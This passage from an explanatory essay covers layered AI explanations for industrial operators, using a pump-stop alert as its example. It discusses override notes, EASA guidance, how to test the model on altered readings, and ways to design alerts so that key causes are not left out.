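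| Altered readings | vibration normal: stop; temperature normal: stop; both normal: keep running; standby unavailable: keep running |
| Operator | opened the override note at 06:12; stopped the pump at 06:14 |

The results for altered readings are the best evidence of which factors mattered. The reasoning trace is weaker evidence but worth keeping. Investigators may also want to test changes that nobody thought of at the time. They can do this only if the record includes the exact input and the company has kept the version of the model that made the decision.

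A reasonable rule is that an alert should include anything that could change what the operator does next. If vibration were normal, for example, the advice to stop the pump would rest entirely on the doubtful temperature reading, so the doubt would belong in the alert: "Stop the pump. The bearing temperature reading is over limit, but its sensor is unreliable. A standby is available."

### Where layering can fail

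Layered explanations let an operator act without reading the whole record, and let an investigator see more than the operator had time to read. This fits EASA's guidance, which calls for concise explanations when time is short and more detail on request. But the operator may never request the detail. If they open the override note for one alert in five, they will miss four out of five warnings that appear only there.

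Designers could require the operator to read the note before an action that is hard to reverse. EASA suggests a similar cross-check by the user for certain decisions (HF-04). This takes time, and people may confirm without reading if the system requires it too often. A short alert also doesn't guarantee that operators will think for themselves. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, even one line of reasoning led people to rely less on information only they had.

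Somebody also has to choose the decisive causes. An alert written by the model could leave one out, as the three-factor lists in Pawar and colleagues' study often did, and the override note might then repeat the omission. Testing the model on altered readings would find some of the missing causes, but each test takes time, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from 8 for three yes-or-no conditions to 262,144 for 18.

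The layers can contradict each other if a language model writes each one separately. Even when a language model only had to combine five answers in the robot study, it often passed on false statements. A safer design would fill in the alert and the override note from the tested record, with fixed wording where possible.

EASA allows alerts to change their level of detail automatically. If such an alert omits the bearing temperature, the operator can't tell whether the temperature is normal or the system left it out to save space. A fixed format would avoid this by always showing all three conditions: "Vibration high. Bearing temperature normal. Standby available." That works for three conditions but not for the 18 facts about a client in Pawar and colleagues' study.

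None of the experiments described here compared a layered explanation with a single text containing the same information. In a fair trial, trained operators would run a simulated plant and receive some wrong advice, and the information that exposes the error would sometimes appear only in the override note. Researchers could then record how often operators opened the note, how many wrong instructions they followed, how many correct ones they overrode, and how long they took.
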